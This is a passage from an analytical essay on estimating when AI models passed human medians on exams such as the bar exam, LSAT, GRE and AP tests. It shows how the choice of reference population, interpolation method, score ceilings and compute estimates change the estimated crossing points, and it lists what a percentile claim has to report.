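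The halfway estimate is too early for two reasons. The median for February candidates is at 0.61, so halfway is 0.11 too early even for them. Using February candidates to stand in for first-time takers adds another 0.27. On the bar exam, then, choosing the wrong reference population causes a larger error than interpolating the wrong quantity.

Interpolating percentiles can put the crossing too early or too late, depending on where the two models fall on the curve relating scores to percentiles. On the LSAT, GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163, at about the 40th and 88th percentiles in OpenAI's table. A line through the percentiles reaches 50 at 0.21 of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while a line through the scores reaches the 2018–19 average of 150.9 earlier, at 0.14.

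Percentiles also distort how fast models appear to improve. The next table divides the line from 213 to 298 into four equal parts and shows how many percentile points a model would gain in each.

| Part of the line | Score points gained | Percentile points, 71% repeaters | Percentile points, first-timers | Percentile points, passers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 21 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 21 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
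| Third quarter | 21 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Fourth quarter | 21 | 19 | 25 | 35 |

The scores rise at a constant rate. Measured against February test-takers, progress looks fairly steady. Against first-timers, it seems to accelerate. Against passers, the model's percentile stays flat for the first two thirds of the rise, then climbs quickly to the middle of the field. An observer who saw only the last column might reasonably conclude that there had been a dramatic change at OpenAI shortly before GPT-4.

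### Crossings on other exams

The reference population also matters on GRE Quantitative, where GPT-3.5 scored 147 and GPT-4 scored 163. The percentiles OpenAI used imply a median of about 154, which is roughly 0.4 of the way from GPT-3.5's score to GPT-4's. In ETS's table for July 2021 to June 2024, the median is about 160, which puts the crossing point at roughly 0.8. Using the newer table alone moves the crossing point nearly as far as switching from February takers to passers does on the bar exam.

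The version of GPT-4 that could not see images scored 157, so it had passed the older median but not the newer one.

On the AP exams, a model's grade corresponds only to a band of percentiles, so no such calculation is possible. We can still tell that models passed a given level if the older model's whole band is below it and the newer model's is above it. The table uses the median student as that level.

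| AP exam | GPT-3.5's band | GPT-4's band | When models passed the median student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 33rd–48th | 84th–100th | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Biology | 62nd–85th | 85th–100th | Before GPT-3.5 |
| Calculus BC | 0th–7th | 43rd–59th | After GPT-3.5, possibly after GPT-4 |
| English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd | After GPT-4 |

The grades place the crossing between the two models only in Macroeconomics, and even there they don't show whether it came early or late. In Calculus BC, GPT-4's grade of 4 corresponds to a band from the 43rd to the 59th percentile, which includes the median, so the grade doesn't show which side of the median GPT-4 was on. OpenAI's bar chart plots the lower end of each band, which would suggest that GPT-4 had not yet passed the median.

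Plotting the lower end of each percentile band gives a conservative estimate of how good a model is, but not of how fast models improve. If the older model was near the top of its band and the newer one near the bottom, the plot overstates the improvement. If the positions were reversed, the plot understates it.

A crossing can't be observed at all if it lies above the percentile where the top score begins. A 5, the top grade in Calculus BC, starts at the 59th percentile, so no grade can show that a model has passed the 75th. A perfect score on GRE Quantitative is now at the 89th percentile, so nobody can measure how long models take to get from the 10th to the 90th on that exam.

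A maximum score can also make a crossing look later than it was. If one model scores 163 on the LSAT and its successor gets the maximum of 180, a straight line between them reaches 174, the median score at Harvard Law School, 65% of the way from the first model to the second. If the successor could have scored 190 on a longer scale, the line should have been steeper, with the crossing at 41%. Several models have now reached 180, so LSAT scores are becoming less useful for estimating when models passed Harvard's median, though they can still show that models passed it.

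When models score near the top of a test, researchers can switch to harder ones. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using benchmarks that were getting attention at the time of each release. It found dramatic gains both times, though it acknowledges that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists. Changing tests keeps them hard enough to be informative, but gains on two different sets of tests are difficult to put on one scale, and most of those tests have no large set of human scores for comparison.

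### How far to trust a line through two models

A straight line fits any two points, so the bar scores alone can't show that scores rose steadily between them. Every crossing in the tables would come later if scores rose slowly at first and then quickly, and earlier if they rose quickly at first. Only the order of the medians, and whether each one is above or below each model's score, would stay the same.

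Later models offer a rough test of the straight line through GPT-3.5's MBE score of 49.2% and GPT-4's 75.7%. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6 × 10²⁵. The line predicts scores of about 83% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude 3 Opus. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 75.0% on official sample questions from a 2023 booklet, and Anthropic reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 85%.

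One model therefore fell about 8 points below the line and the other about 13 above it. These gaps suggest that training compute only loosely predicts bar exam scores when the models come from different companies or years. They don't refute a straight line, because the questions and prompts differed, and prompting alone moved GPT-4's score by almost 9 points.

The test is also weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI estimated the compute of both models from their benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2, nearly as much as the whole effect of changing the bar exam population. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates in any analysis of how scores depend on compute, since they already assume that relationship.

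GPT-3.5 also refers to more than one model. The score of 213 is ChatGPT's. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* had earlier tested text-davinci-003, another model in the series, which got 50.3% on a complete practice MBE with its best prompt and settings. The two multiple-choice results are so close that it hardly matters which model is used for that comparison. On the essays, some of the 43-point gain could come from better training in following instructions rather than more compute.

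Training compute works even less well as the horizontal axis for reasoning models, which gain much of their advantage by using more compute when they answer. GPT-5 scored higher on the LSAT with its thinking phase than without it, on the same training compute, so a chart of score against training compute would need two points for one model. This is why Epoch AI does not try to infer the training compute of o1 or o3 from their scores.

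Newer models don't always use more training compute, either. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably spent more on GPT-5's development once experiments are included. On a chart of this kind, a line joining the models in release order would turn back on itself. For models since 2024, a crossing date is easier to defend than a crossing in compute, because anyone can check a model's release date.

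### What a percentile claim has to report

Estimating a crossing requires the scores, not just the percentiles, of at least one model below the human level and one above it. The models should take the same exam with the same instructions, and the same people should mark their essays. Running each model several times would show how much the estimated crossing could move by chance. If the exam reports grades, the estimate also requires both ends of each grade's band.

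Anyone making the claim also has to identify the human candidates by exam, place and date, and state whether they include repeaters. A median and a measure of spread are enough to redo the calculation if scores roughly follow a normal curve, though a full table is better. OpenAI could have provided most of this for the bar exam by reporting that GPT-4 scored 298 and GPT-3.5 scored 213, on a scale where the February 2019 candidates in Illinois had a median of 264, a 10th percentile of about 231 and a 90th percentile of 300. Readers who preferred to compare the models with July candidates or first-timers could then have substituted those groups' scores.

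To estimate the crossing point in terms of compute, we would need the developer to publish the model's training compute, or at least a range, and how much compute the model used while answering. Outside estimates of compute should come with an interval and a note on whether they were derived from test scores.

If only the score or the percentile is available, the score is more useful. A reader can look up an LSAT score of 163 in any year's percentile table, but can't convert "the top 10%" to a score without knowing which group of test takers the percentile is based on.

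Using a fixed pass mark avoids having to choose a reference population. The same straight line reaches the lowest pass mark for the Uniform Bar Exam, 260, at 0.55 of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the highest at the time, Arizona's 273, at 0.71. By the same compute estimates, those points correspond to about 3.2 and 4.4 times GPT-3.5's training compute.
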